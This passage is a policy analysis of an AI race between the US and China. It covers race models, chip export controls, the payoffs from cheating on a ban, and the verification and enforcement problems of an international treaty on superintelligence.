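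Stafford and colleagues instead asked whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, each state chooses to wait, build a safer version of the technology, or build a more powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, more hostility between the states never makes the race safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard doesn't cut corners and a wide gap is safer. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners who are behind but still near enough to win by cheating.

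American chip controls could calm the race if they put China far behind, but if they leave it angry and only a few months behind, they could lead it to gamble to catch up. Nobody can measure hostility precisely enough to know which case applies.

The two-state model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that chip controls are enough. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the laggard stops sprinting once it expects a worse catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. So evidence about the danger might do more to slow China than export rules.

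Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the total risk. If a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have held back may decide to build it. This is less likely when the states are very hostile to each other, because they would have taken the risk anyway. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is therefore more likely to reduce the risk if relations are bad.

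### Cheating

Suppose the two governments in the table have agreed to a ban and one of them considers cheating. If the other doesn't notice, the cheat gets 8. If the other notices in time, the race resumes and both get 3. With a probability q that the other notices, cheating is worth

8(1 − q) + 3q = 8 − 5q

which is less than 6 once q is above 40%. If a secret lead were worth 18 because of its military value, q would have to be above 80%. Sanctions that cost the cheat another 3 would lower these figures to 25% and about 67%.

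Scher and colleagues reply that large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from very few factories, and that intelligence agencies would be looking for them. This is a good answer for large runs but a much weaker one for research on a few chips. The Soviet case is also a reason not to rely on whistleblowers, since Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to reach the West.

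### Concentrated power

A treaty that lets governments track chips, monitor training and interview researchers would give them powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

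The reply depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may reasonably accept the inspections, while someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. Other countries also have reason to object to a council that starts with two members. Kumari warns that these countries could have little influence if Washington and Beijing set the rules.

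### Enforcement that risks war

The hardest case is a state that refuses to join, survives the sanctions and keeps building. Scher and colleagues point out that countries have intervened before to stop others from acquiring forbidden weapons. Those interventions have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear program. An attack on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

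Supporters can answer that a coalition of the United States and China would rarely need force, because few countries could build advanced AI without their chips or trade. But no coalition could safely attack either of those two countries. If one of them left the treaty, the other could do little except impose sanctions and start racing again. That race would be short because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave much more time to respond. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

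### Smaller agreements first

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. The incident channel from September would fit that first stage.

Amodei's plan for global coordination also has levels. According to Kumari, it begins with bans on particular dangerous uses, then moves to a global standards body and tests of models for severe risks, and later to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks any agreement must either have strong verification or be limited enough that a government that cheated wouldn't gain an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons could be limited enough, but a general slowdown would need strong verification.

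Earlier arms treaties limited what each side could detect. The New Indian Express cites the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. Later treaties limited missiles, which could be counted by satellite. Satellite images can't show whether the AI in a data center is training its successor or answering users' questions, so a limit on how fast AI improves itself would need inspectors inside the building.
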